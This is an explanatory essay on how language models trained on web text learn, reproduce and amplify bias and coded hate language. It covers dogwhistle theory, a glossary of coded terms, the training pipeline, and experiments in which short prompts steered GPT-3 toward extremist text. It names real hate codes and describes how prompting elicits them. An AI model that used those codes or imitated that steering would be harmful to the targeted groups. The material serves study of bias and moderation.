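# How language models trained on web text learn, repeat and amplify bias and coded hate language

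## Coded hate language and how a language model learns from web text

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. Much of that text is biased, meaning it systematically treats or describes some social groups differently from others. Some of it is openly hateful, and much more of it repeats ordinary stereotypes. It also includes coded hate language, meaning words, numbers or symbols that carry a hateful meaning for some readers but look harmless to others. Models can learn and repeat all of this. Coded language is the hardest to deal with because people who do not know the code cannot recognize it in the training data or in the model's output.

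### One word, several audiences

Most English speakers use "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, or at home in many countries, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. Under Stalin, Soviet authorities accused Jews of being "rootless cosmopolitans" and arrested and tortured people in a campaign against them, according to *cosmopolitan elite*, an entry in the American Jewish Committee's glossary of antisemitic terms. The same entry describes "cosmopolitan elite" as a current far-right code for Jews and liberals who supposedly control America or lack loyalty to it.

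A July 2019 speech by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shows how the two senses of "cosmopolitan" coexist. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, Hawley (2019) used the word a dozen times, attacking a "cosmopolitan consensus" and calling for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". A listener who takes the word literally hears a complaint about a globalised upper class that favours free trade and immigration and thinks little of patriotism. The speech gives plenty of support for that reading, quoting academics who defend world citizenship, among them the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. But a listener steeped in antisemitic writing can hear the same sentences as a claim that a rich, rootless group with no loyalty to the nation has been running it for its own benefit.

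Some listeners recognise the code and object to it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Senator’s speech on ‘cosmopolitan elites’* collected their reactions and the replies. The columnist Paul Krugman told Jews who were not scared by the word "cosmopolitan" to read some history. Hawley answered that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds, and that he meant the word as Nussbaum does. Yoram Hazony, who organised the conference, called it a normal term in political theory. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, found nothing outwardly antisemitic in the speech but said that its phrases might resonate with extremists.

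The literal meaning makes the denial possible, and the denial is equally plausible whether or not it is true. Nobody can determine from the transcript what Hawley intended, and a language model would have only the transcript.

### What a dogwhistle is

Expressions of this kind are dogwhistles, which send one message to a general audience and a second, often hateful, message to a narrower one. Readers who catch the hidden meaning are the in-group, and those who take the words literally are the out-group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, explain that the speaker sends both a message and a persona, which is a signal of what sort of person is talking. The in-group combines the two to reach the coded meaning, while the out-group recovers only the message. Torices (2021), in *Understanding dogwhistles politics*, adds a third, "mindful" audience of people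 like Krugman, whom the speaker did not mean to reach but who recognize the dogwhistle and can denounce it.

That account builds on work by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, who divide dogwhistles into two types. In the first, which McCready (2020) calls identifying in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, everyone hears the same message, but some listeners also learn who the speaker is. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most of the country heard a pleasantry, while evangelicals heard a phrase from a hymn and took Bush for one of their own. The second type, enriching, also changes the message for some listeners. When the congressman Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 of men not working "in our inner cities", everyone heard a reference to a place, and some listeners also heard a claim about Black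 neighbourhoods. Henderson and McCready (2024) keep this division in their book *Signaling without Saying*.

McCready models the identifying type as a problem of inference. A listener begins with some belief about the speaker's persona *p*, hears a message *m*, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

A listener's new belief in a persona is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how likely a person of that sort would be to choose those words. Listeners can differ in how they judge that likelihood. Suppose two listeners each give a politician a 20 per cent chance of being an evangelical. One knows the hymn and thinks evangelicals are twenty times as likely as anyone else to say "wonder-working power", so that listener's estimate rises to 83 per cent. The other thinks any speechwriter might have produced the phrase, so the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The speaker's payoff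 is summed over all the listeners and depends partly on how much each approves of the persona they infer. A dogwhistle therefore benefits the speaker when it wins over the people who detect it and goes unnoticed by those who would disapprove. For enriching dogwhistles, McCready adds the condition that a listener recovers the richer message only by recognising the persona.

McCready argues that the hidden meaning of a coded expression is not part of its conventional meaning, but does depend on the particular wording. Someone who calls Angela Merkel "a kraut" cannot coherently add that they have nothing against Germans, because contempt is part of what the word means. Someone who says that a person is "on welfare" can coherently deny any hostility, so the hidden content of "welfare" is not part of its conventional meaning. Nor can the effect follow from the literal content alone, because "downtown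 neighborhoods" refers to much the same places as "inner city" but lacks the racial charge. A program that learns from patterns of words might well pick up a link between a wording and a hidden meaning. How that meaning shifts with the speaker and the audience is much harder to learn from web pages, which often omit both.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul classifies dogwhistles differently, by whether the audience is aware of the signal and whether the speaker means to send it. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) defines an overt dogwhistle as one whose coded message the target audience recognises. A covert dogwhistle influences people without their realising it. Either can be intentional or unintentional, which makes four types.

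An example of the overt intentional case is Bush making a point of opposing the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen. This baffled most viewers, since nobody defends the ruling. But opponents of abortion, who often compare the ruling with *Roe v. Wade*, could take his remark as a sign that he wanted *Roe* overturned. For the overt unintentional case, Saul imagines a left-wing debate opponent who worries about seeming soft on slavery, so he starts denouncing Dred Scott too and unknowingly signals opposition to abortion.

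An example of a covert intentional dogwhistle is a 1988 television advertisement for George H. W. Bush about Willie Horton, who committed rape and assault while on furlough from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. Saul argues, from research on voters at the time, that it made viewers' existing racial attitudes influence their vote. Most of the reporters who then replayed the advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning were dogwhistling covertly but unintentionally. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" because they extend the reach of the original, and holds that the people who repeat a dogwhistle in this way are not responsible for the original.

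Saul's later post *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses the plainer names "overt code" and "covert effect". Neo-Nazis use the number 88 as an overt code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but 88 can also be a graduation year. Torices points out that identifying and enriching dogwhistles are both overt in Saul's sense, because they require listeners to recognise something, and that the same expression can be overt for some hearers and covert for others.

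Scholars disagree on whether a dogwhistle can be unintentional. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which presents a dataset of dogwhistles in context, lists Saul among those who think it can and cites others who treat intent as essential. Under Saul's definition, an unintentional dogwhistle is one used unwittingly with the same effect as an intentional one, so a language model could produce one if its text had that effect on readers. Under the stricter definition, a model could do so only if it had the required intent.

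### A glossary of 340 terms

Most earlier research studied only a few dogwhistles, often just one. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English dogwhistles, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic papers, journalism, blogs and community-run wikis. Each entry includes a sourced explanation and at least one real example, with who said it, where and when. For example, the entry for "sex-based rights" gives the in-group meaning as the claim that trans people threaten the rights of other women, and illustrates it with a 2020 tweet by J. K. Rowling.

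The glossary classifies every term by register, persona and type. Register separates the 193 formal or offline terms, which a mainstream politician might use, from the 147 informal ones that developed on the internet. Persona is the identity the term signals. Of the entries, 76 are racist, 73 antisemitic, 73 transphobic and 48 white supremacist, and far fewer are Islamophobic, anti-vaccine, religious or signal other identities. Type extends Henderson and McCready's division. About a quarter of the entries signal only a persona, and the rest also change the message, either by replacing a group's name or by naming a concept.

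| What the term does | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals only the speaker's identity | 87 | triple parentheses around a name |
| Names a group through a stereotype | 64 | cosmopolitan |
| Describes a group through a stereotype | 34 | inner city |
| Replaces a group's name with an arbitrary or similar-sounding word | 27 | Skype, Yahoo |
| Uses a person or institution to stand for a group | 10 | George Soros |
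| Names a policy | 41 | law and order |
| Names a value | 37 | sex-based rights |
| Names another concept, or makes an in-joke | 40 | New World Order |

The terms in the table differ a good deal in how easily their coded meaning can be inferred from the words themselves. A stereotype-based term such as "cosmopolitan" relies on an association that already exists in ordinary text, whereas "Skype" and "Yahoo" do not. White supremacists on the message board 4chan replaced slurs with the names of technology products so that a filter could not block the slur without blocking the product.

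The glossary's compilers acknowledge its limits. It covers mostly American politics. The compilers are outsiders to the groups that use nearly all of the terms as code, and those groups have no reason to correct their mistakes. The glossary also treats each term as either a dogwhistle or not, although most entries have innocent meanings that may be far more common. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" have served as antisemitic codes, but people mostly use them to talk about banking. A term's presence in a text is therefore weak evidence of hate, which limits what counts based on the glossary can show.

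### Why the terms keep changing

A dogwhistle works because one audience knows what it signals and another doesn't, but repeated use tends to spread that knowledge. In McCready's terms, once enough outsiders learn which sort of speaker favours a phrase, they draw the same inference as the in-group, and the speaker starts to face consequences for using it. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a life cycle of rise and decline along these lines. It weighs a term's sensitivity and specificity, which are roughly whether the term reaches its intended audience and whether it reaches only that audience.

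Mendelsohn and colleagues found traces of such a cycle in a century of speeches in the US Congress. They scored the speakers who used each term on a liberal-conservative scale derived from their votes. Those who said "property rights" grew steadily more conservative from the 1960s, while those who said "welfare reform" did not shift until the 1990s. In 1988 the speakers who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative. Soon afterwards, those who mentioned him were markedly more liberal, because critics had called the advertisement racist and speakers now used his name as a reproach. The scores do not separate coded from literal uses, so they illustrate the pattern more than prove it.

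The cycle runs faster online, where both automated moderation and human disapproval drive it. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites the triple parentheses that antisemites began putting around Jewish names in 2014 and "the noticing", a hashtag that 4chan users spread in October 2022. Outsiders worked out what both meant. *Coded Hate*, from the Anti-Defamation League, shows a video with the hashtag "austrianpainter", a reference to Hitler. By December 2025, CyberWell (2025), a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism online, was asking platforms to watch for "juice", the juice-box emoji and "tiny hat". People with no hateful purpose also use coded words to avoid moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak", respellings and substitutes such as "unalive" for kill and "seggs" for sex, which users coin to discuss sensitive subjects without triggering a filter.

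The meaning of a coded term can change. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* reports cases in which a term from the Mendelsohn glossary carried a covert meaning other than the listed one. These cases were infrequent, but far more common in informal posts than in formal speech. Automatic searches for new codes can also produce uncertain results. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found "Wakandans", from the fictional country in the *Black Panther* films, in a post where it replaced a racist slur, which looks like a real discovery. It also lists "oligarchy" as an antisemitic code, based on a post about the "deep state", but that reading is less secure because the post also works as an ordinary complaint about the powerful. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) classifies coded language by how it encodes meaning, which should stay useful longer than a list of words.

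### From web page to chatbot

Developers turn web text into a chatbot in five steps: crawling, filtering, pretraining, post-training and deployment. Biased text or biased judgement can enter at each step.

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes large collections of these pages, and developers add books, computer code and reference works. Bias enters at this step because people wrote the pages, and some people write far more than others. The pages include open hate, and *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in training data, prints an antisemitic blog post among its samples. Coded hate may be more widespread. The UCI School of Social Sciences' *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) reports on two Reddit communities with a total of 34,500 users. Fewer than 7 per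 cent had posted explicitly antisemitic content, and 28 per cent had posted content flagged only for implicit terms. Two subreddits are a narrow sample, so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere. Crawlers also save the articles and wikis that explain the codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could decode some dogwhistles, but they could not tell whether it had learned them from extremists or from the people exposing them.

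Next, developers filter out menus, advertisements, duplicates and pages that look like spam. They often also run a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how abusive a text is. Each filter reflects somebody's judgement about what good text looks like. A classifier that detects slurs and insults will tend to let through pages that express the same hostility in coded language, and a crude one may remove harmless pages that merely mention a minority. Either error changes what the model later learns about a group.

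Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it produces what researchers call a base model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

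L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Here xₜ is the token at position t in a text of T tokens, and p_θ is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it. The loss measures how unlikely the actual tokens were under the model, on average. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, but adds a lot if the model gave nearly all the probability to other tokens.

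Suppose that in a certain kind of forum thread the word after "cosmopolitan" is "elite" 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives "elite" a probability of 10 per cent, and all other words combined 90 per cent, has an average loss of 0.76, using natural logarithms. At 50 per cent the loss is 0.69, and at 30 per cent it is 0.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data, whatever they are, and the loss formula has no term for whether a text is true, fair or hateful.

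A model can learn a word's hidden sense in the same way. If posts that attack "cosmopolitans" also mention bankers, disloyalty and Jewish surnames more often than other posts do, a model that learns this pattern predicts those posts better, which lowers its loss. The model never receives a label marking the word as code. The word "cosmopolitan" also appears in travel magazines and cocktail recipes, and the earlier words on the page help the model tell which sense applies.

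A base model continues text and is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and on rewards for completing tasks. Much of this work aims to stop abusive output. Post-training can also introduce bias, since the examples and preferences reflect the views of whoever supplied them. A rater who doesn't know a dogwhistle's coded meaning will read it literally and see no reason to mark the answer down.

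Finally, developers deploy the model. It continues a text made up of the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions and any web pages the system looks up, and any of these can introduce bias that the training data did not contain. Users then publish some of the output, crawlers save it, and it becomes synthetic text in the training data of later models.

### Reproduction, amplification and seeding

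Three distinct problems can arise when a language model learns from web text. Seeding is the entry of biased or hateful text into the training data, either by accident, as when a crawler saves an extremist forum, or on purpose, as when somebody plants pages for crawlers to find. Reproduction means that the model's output shows a biased pattern about as often as the training text does. Amplification means that the output shows the pattern more often or more strongly than the training text does.

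The way a developer sets up text generation can determine whether a model reproduces a bias or amplifies it. Suppose that, after a certain phrase about nurses, the training text continues with "she" 60 per cent of the time and "he" 40 per cent, and that the model has learned these figures exactly. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, it will continue with "she" about 60 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, it will continue with "she" every time. Showing that a model amplifies a bias requires comparing its output with the training text, but outsiders often lack figures for that text because developers seldom release their data.

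A model amplifies a pattern when it produces that pattern more often than its training data does. Saul's term "amplifier dogwhistle" is about how many people a phrase reaches, so a model that only reproduces its data could still be an amplifier in Saul's sense if it repeats a coded phrase to readers who would never have visited the forum it came from.

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem bias in language models is. Some argue that models repeat the form of human language without its meaning, and can produce a dogwhistle without understanding what it conveys. Others argue that bias is inherent in modelling human text, because the patterns a model uses to predict what people write include their prejudices. A third group sees bias as a fault that developers can correct with better data and training.

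## The view that models repeat coded language without understanding it

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its usual name. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together according to how probable they are, without reference to what they mean. The paper argues that the web over-represents the views of dominant groups, and that a model trained on the web learns only the form of what people wrote there. On this view, readers supply a meaning when they see the output, and the output then spreads stereotypes to those readers and to any later models trained on it.

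### Whose text the models learn from

Bender and colleagues describe how the range of people represented narrows between the population and the training data. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI gathered the text for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of US Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors are women or girls. Moderation can narrow the range further. Twitter suspended some people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who leave such sites to write their own blogs attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find their writing.

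The filter for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a dataset that Google used for a very large model, removes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and they include "twink", so the filter also discards pages that gay men wrote about themselves.

These facts show who writes the text, but they are only indirect evidence of what it contains. Bender and colleagues go further and conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. That is plausible, but figures on users' age and sex cannot establish it.

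### Form and meaning

The second step, that a model learns only form, rests on an argument by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to evoke. Formally, it is a set of pairs (e, i):

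M ⊆ E × I

To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends to communicate by it. A listener first works out the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one occasion to the next, then infers the speaker's intent from that meaning, the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind.

Bender and Koller's scheme helps explain why dogwhistles are a hard case, although they do not discuss them. Everyone who heard Hawley say "cosmopolitan consensus" heard the same expression (e) and could understand its literal meaning (s). They inferred different intents because they knew or assumed different things about Hawley and the history of the word "cosmopolitan".

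Training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of such text is enough to learn M, or even conventional meanings, because these also connect language to things outside it. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

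The octopus can manage small talk, since such messages only need to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus can only send what B used to send in similar exchanges, such as praise for the idea. A may accept this as a real answer, but any sense it makes comes from A's interpretation. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar prompt, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

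They argue likewise that a model trained on every Java program on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run, could not learn to execute one. But they acknowledge that some of that code consists of tests that state which output a program should give for a certain input, and that a system equipped to interpret those tests would be learning from more than form. The argument therefore strictly applies only to systems that learn from form alone.

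### How a model can repeat a code that nobody has labelled

A model can reproduce a coded word without a definition of it, as long as the word occurs in two kinds of context with different vocabularies in its training text.

Suppose that 1,000 pages in a training set contain "cosmopolitan". Of these, 950 are about travel, food and fashion, and 50 are antisemitic posts that use the word as code. If "bankers" soon follows the word in 20 per cent of the antisemitic posts and 0.1 per cent of the other pages, it does so in about 1.1 per cent of all 1,000 pages.

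Now a user enters a prompt that complains about people with no loyalty to their country and then mentions "cosmopolitan". If such complaints are 100 times as common in the antisemitic posts as in the other pages, the probability that the text is of the antisemitic kind rises from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. The probability of "bankers" rises to about 17 per cent, some fifteen times its average. For a word w and kinds of page k:

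P(w | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(w | k)

McCready's listener makes much the same calculation, but infers a persona rather than a kind of page. A model that learns the frequencies well will behave as though it had made the calculation about pages, even though it has no list of the kinds of page.

Most current language models do this with a design called a transformer. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each token starts as a generic list of numbers. Successive layers of the network then update those numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. This mechanism, called attention, gives "cosmopolitan" different numbers after a complaint about disloyalty than in a hotel review, so the model's predictions for the next words also differ.

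Arbitrary codes can spread in the same way. When 4chan users write "Skype" in place of a slur, the surrounding words are mostly those of racist complaints rather than of video calls. A prompt in the style of those posts makes "Skype" a likely continuation, and "Yahoo" too if the same posts use both. An in-group reader could decode the model's output even if no page in the training data explained the code.

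Many web pages explain such codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggested controlling whether a model's training data contained these explanations, to test whether it could learn covert meanings from usage alone, but they left the experiment to future work. If the two-context mechanism is right, a model trained without the explanations would still use the codes in the right contexts. It is less clear whether the model could also say what they meant.

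### What the models of 2020 wrote

Early experiments showed how strongly a prompt could steer a model, although most of them measured open abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first half of each as a prompt. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The researchers scored the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and counted a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as toxic.

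GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the roughly 77,000 non-toxic prompts, and the other models did so for between 44 and 60 per cent. For toxic prompts the range was 82 to 90 per cent. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a prompt counted if just one of its 25 continuations was toxic. If every non-toxic prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, a 50 per cent chance over 25 attempts would mean about one toxic continuation in 37, which is still far too many for an autocomplete tool with millions of users.

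All five models produced extremely toxic text in response to 1,225 of the prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to include an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or appeared in forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. This fits the two-context account, because a prompt can contain no abuse and still resemble the start of an abusive text. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and swearwords, its toxicity rate for harmless prompts fell only from 48 to 43 per cent.

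Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier relies heavily on obvious words and can miss subtler bias, so a model could have written a string of dogwhistles and still received a good score.

For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) questioned GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of satanic elites. At first its answers were neutral and mostly factual, and one mentioned that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments. The researchers then put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions. GPT-3's answers now resembled a believer's, and included a denial that QAnon was antisemitic on the grounds that the movement opposed the "Deep State". The added text led GPT-3 to produce both the movement's vocabulary and the sort of denial that usually accompanies a dogwhistle.

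Getting extremist text out of GPT-2 had taken far more work. The same research centre had trained that model for 10 to 12 hours on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, after which everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few lines of prompt, and it could also imitate neo-Nazi forum threads with several participants. McGuffie and Newhouse printed samples from their first or second attempt at each prompt, which guards against picking only the most striking ones. The samples show that GPT-3 could produce such text, but McGuffie and Newhouse did not measure how often it did so or test the text on readers.

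The problem persisted in a later, larger model from Google. *GLaM* (2021) reports a version of the RealToxicityPrompts test in which the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Even when a prompt had low toxicity, at least one of its several continuations was very likely to be toxic.

The models in these experiments were essentially base models, whereas today's chatbots have also had post-training, in which they learn from ratings that favour harmless answers. A current chatbot is much less likely to continue a racist thread just because the prompt resembles one. The 2020 figures therefore help show what pretraining on web text teaches a model, but not how often today's products write abuse.

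### What readers add

In the third step of the parrot argument, Bender and colleagues say that readers interpret a text by picturing who wrote it, what that person believes and what they are trying to do. Readers do this even for authors they have never met, and they carry the habit over to text that has no author. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police read the translation as a threat and arrested him.

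A dogwhistle depends especially heavily on readers' habit of imagining a speaker, because an in-group reader has to work out the speaker's persona to reach the coded message. Someone who reads "cosmopolitan elite" in an unsigned post may picture an antisemitic author even if a program wrote the post. Bender and colleagues expect such output to distress members of the targeted group, and to reinforce other readers' prejudices and so lead to discrimination. They base this mostly on research into human speech and prejudice, not on tests of people reading model output. They also point out that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it.

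### Whether a speaker without intentions can dogwhistle

If a language model is a stochastic parrot, it has no communicative intent, so it cannot use dogwhistles under a definition that requires intent. The dataset in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* leans towards requiring intent. In a validation check, 10.6 per cent of examples were classed as false positives. In most of these, the speaker used the term in its coded sense but was not aiming to discriminate against the targeted group, for instance when referring to other people's rhetoric.

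Saul puts more weight on effects, and considers two ways to describe someone who unknowingly passes on a covert dogwhistle. The first treats whoever devised the phrase as, in an important sense, the real speaker, because the repetition serves that person's plan. The second treats the person who repeats it as the speaker, and the dogwhistle as an unintended effect of their words. Saul prefers the second because people should answer for the effects of what they say, even when someone has manipulated them into saying it. This account also allows for dogwhistles that nobody planned, and Saul mentions a suggestion that "crafty" is one in sports commentary, where it signals that a player is white.

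DiMarco (2023), in *Models as Dogwhistles*, extends the idea to scientific models, meaning simplified representations such as equations and simulations. DiMarco counts a speech act as a dogwhistle if listeners in good faith interpret it differently, some interpretations are more inflammatory than others, and the speaker can plausibly deny the offending one. The main example is a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which used a mathematical model to argue that diverse groups of "problem solvers" can outperform groups of the most able ones. Whatever Hong and Page intended, some readers took the problem solvers to be people and saw an argument for diversity in institutions, while the mathematician Abigail Thompson took them to be algorithms and said the paper misused mathematics.

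DiMarco leaves intention out of the definition partly because it is hard to establish, especially for a paper with several authors. Leaving it out also lets critics object to a dogwhistle without accusing anyone of bad faith. Both reasons apply at least as well to chatbot text. But neither Saul nor DiMarco discusses language models, and extending their accounts to models requires a further argument. The people who unwittingly repeat a dogwhistle in Saul's account, and the scientists in DiMarco's, intend to say something even if they intend no coded message. If a model intends nothing, its output may not be a speech act.

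One solution is to look for a human speaker. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text without noticing a code in it is in much the same position as the reporters who replayed the Willie Horton advertisement. When a chatbot answers a user directly, the best candidate is probably the company that runs it. Another solution is to use the word "dogwhistle" only for what people say, and to say only that a model's output can have the same effect. The reader sees the same words either way, so the choice matters more for deciding who is responsible than for judging the harm.

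### Whether predicting text requires modelling what writers mean

The main objection to the parrot view is that a model may need to track what writers mean to predict their text well. Training pushes a model to distinguish an antisemite's "cosmopolitan" from a travel writer's. If the model also learns which groups the antisemite means and what they are accused of, it is harder to argue that it has learned nothing about the code's meaning.

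Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model can do nothing but predict tokens because developers pretrained it to do that. This inference overlooks post-training, and it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. They recommend looking inside trained models instead. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal numbers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When they then erase that information, the model makes mistakes in verb agreement, which shows that it was using the information.

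The same method could test for coded meaning. Researchers would train a probe to separate coded from literal uses of "cosmopolitan", then alter that part of the model's internal state and see whether its continuations shifted from text about bankers to text about restaurants. A shift would show that the model uses the distinction. It probably would not persuade Bender and Koller that the model understands the word, because they already accept that models capture similarities between words. They call this a weak reflection of meaning, because nothing ties it to the world outside the text. They also warn that high scores can mislead. BERT, an early Google model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance once researchers added examples so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer.

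Other philosophers disagree about how much a speaker needs in order to mean something. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a name refers to a thing through a chain of use that goes back to whoever first named it, even if the present speaker knows little about it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in this way if the model counts as part of a linguistic community. A critic can reply that the speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do, but Pepp answers that mechanical repetition is enough. This defence works better for literal meanings than for dogwhistles. If McCready is right that the hidden message is not part of a phrase's conventional meaning, a model cannot acquire that message from the convention alone.

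Results since 2020 support the objection. Bender and Koller expected their octopus to fail once a task required more than plausible phrasing, yet Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Bender and Koller's argument can still hold, because it applies only to systems that learn from form alone. But chatbots now also learn from human judgements and from rewards for completing tasks, so the argument no longer covers most of the systems people use.

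This view may still hold for much coded language. Extra training teaches a model what an expression means only if that training bears on the expression. Raters who miss a code teach the model nothing about it, so a chatbot could understand sticks and catapults well but have only patterns of use to go on for a new dogwhistle. A fuller grasp of meaning would not necessarily make a model safer, either. A model that learned what antisemites mean by a word might also absorb their associations, and the linguist Philip Resnik argues that bias is inherent in models of this kind.

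## The view that bias is inherent in modelling human text

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) argues that a language model learns prejudice the same way it learns grammar. Training rewards a model for matching human text closely, and the people who wrote that text hold prejudices. Resnik concludes that harmful bias follows from the design of large language models and is not a bug that developers can fix. This is a position paper with no experiments of its own.

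### Bias as prior disposition

Researchers often leave the word "bias" undefined. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models gave no working definition. Resnik starts from a dictionary definition of bias as a predisposition for or against something, and expresses it as a quantity.

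A system f receives an input a and produces an output o, with probabilities that depend on its internal parameters X. Resnik compares the system's response to this particular input with its response when the input is left out of account:

B = 1 / D( P_f(o | a; X) ‖ P_f(o; X) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The less the input changes the output, the smaller D becomes and the larger the bias B. A system that completely ignores its input has infinite bias.

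Suppose a program writing about plumbers uses "he" 80 per cent of the time overall and "she" the rest. It then receives a passage about a female plumber. If it still writes "he" 75 per cent of the time, D is about 0.007 and B is about 135. If it writes "he" only 5 per cent of the time, B is about 0.75. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) runs a similar test on a Dutch language model, using sentences such as "She is a plumber" to see whether the pronoun overrides the model's earlier associations.

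Bias in this sense is often harmless or useful, since learning anything requires some prior expectations. Resnik therefore adds a second definition, for harmful bias. It compares the system's output probabilities given its full representation of the input (P_full) with its output probabilities when that representation excludes anything unacceptable to use, such as an applicant's race (P_allowed).

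B_h = 1 / D( P_full ‖ P_allowed )

The formula as printed is inverted. If a hiring program ignores race entirely, the two distributions are identical, so D is zero and the formula gives infinite harmful bias. Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which a response arises from unacceptable uses of information, which matches D, not its inverse. The error matters little because the rest of the argument does not use the formula.

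Deciding which information is unacceptable is a harder problem. Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that general writing has no standard like the one the law can supply for a hiring decision. They would rather ask what position a model's text takes, and who is answerable for it, than how far it deviates from neutral. Resnik agrees that harm depends on social norms, and suggests that people may always dispute the concept of "bias", as they do "art" and "fairness". Dogwhistles are difficult for either approach. Few people would defend the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan", but the reactions to Hawley's speech showed that they can disagree about whether a given text carries it.

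### From human text to what lies behind it

Resnik treats a language model as an approximation of the true distribution of human writing, Pr_L(w), over strings of words w. The model's distribution, Pr_M(w), is better the closer it is to Pr_L(w). Nobody can observe Pr_L directly, so developers minimise the model's loss on a very large sample of text.

The words also have causes that do not appear on the page, such as the writer's grammar, beliefs and attitudes. Resnik calls these causes x and the words w, and models them with a joint distribution, Pr(x, w). He thinks it would be "shocking" if models that predict human text so well had not captured important parts of x, though a model could in principle match the words without capturing any of it. Besides syntax and everyday physics, x includes racial stereotypes, extreme nationalism and misinformation. Resnik writes that "a lot of what's in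 people's heads sucks". The loss falls when a model captures any of this that helps it predict the next word.

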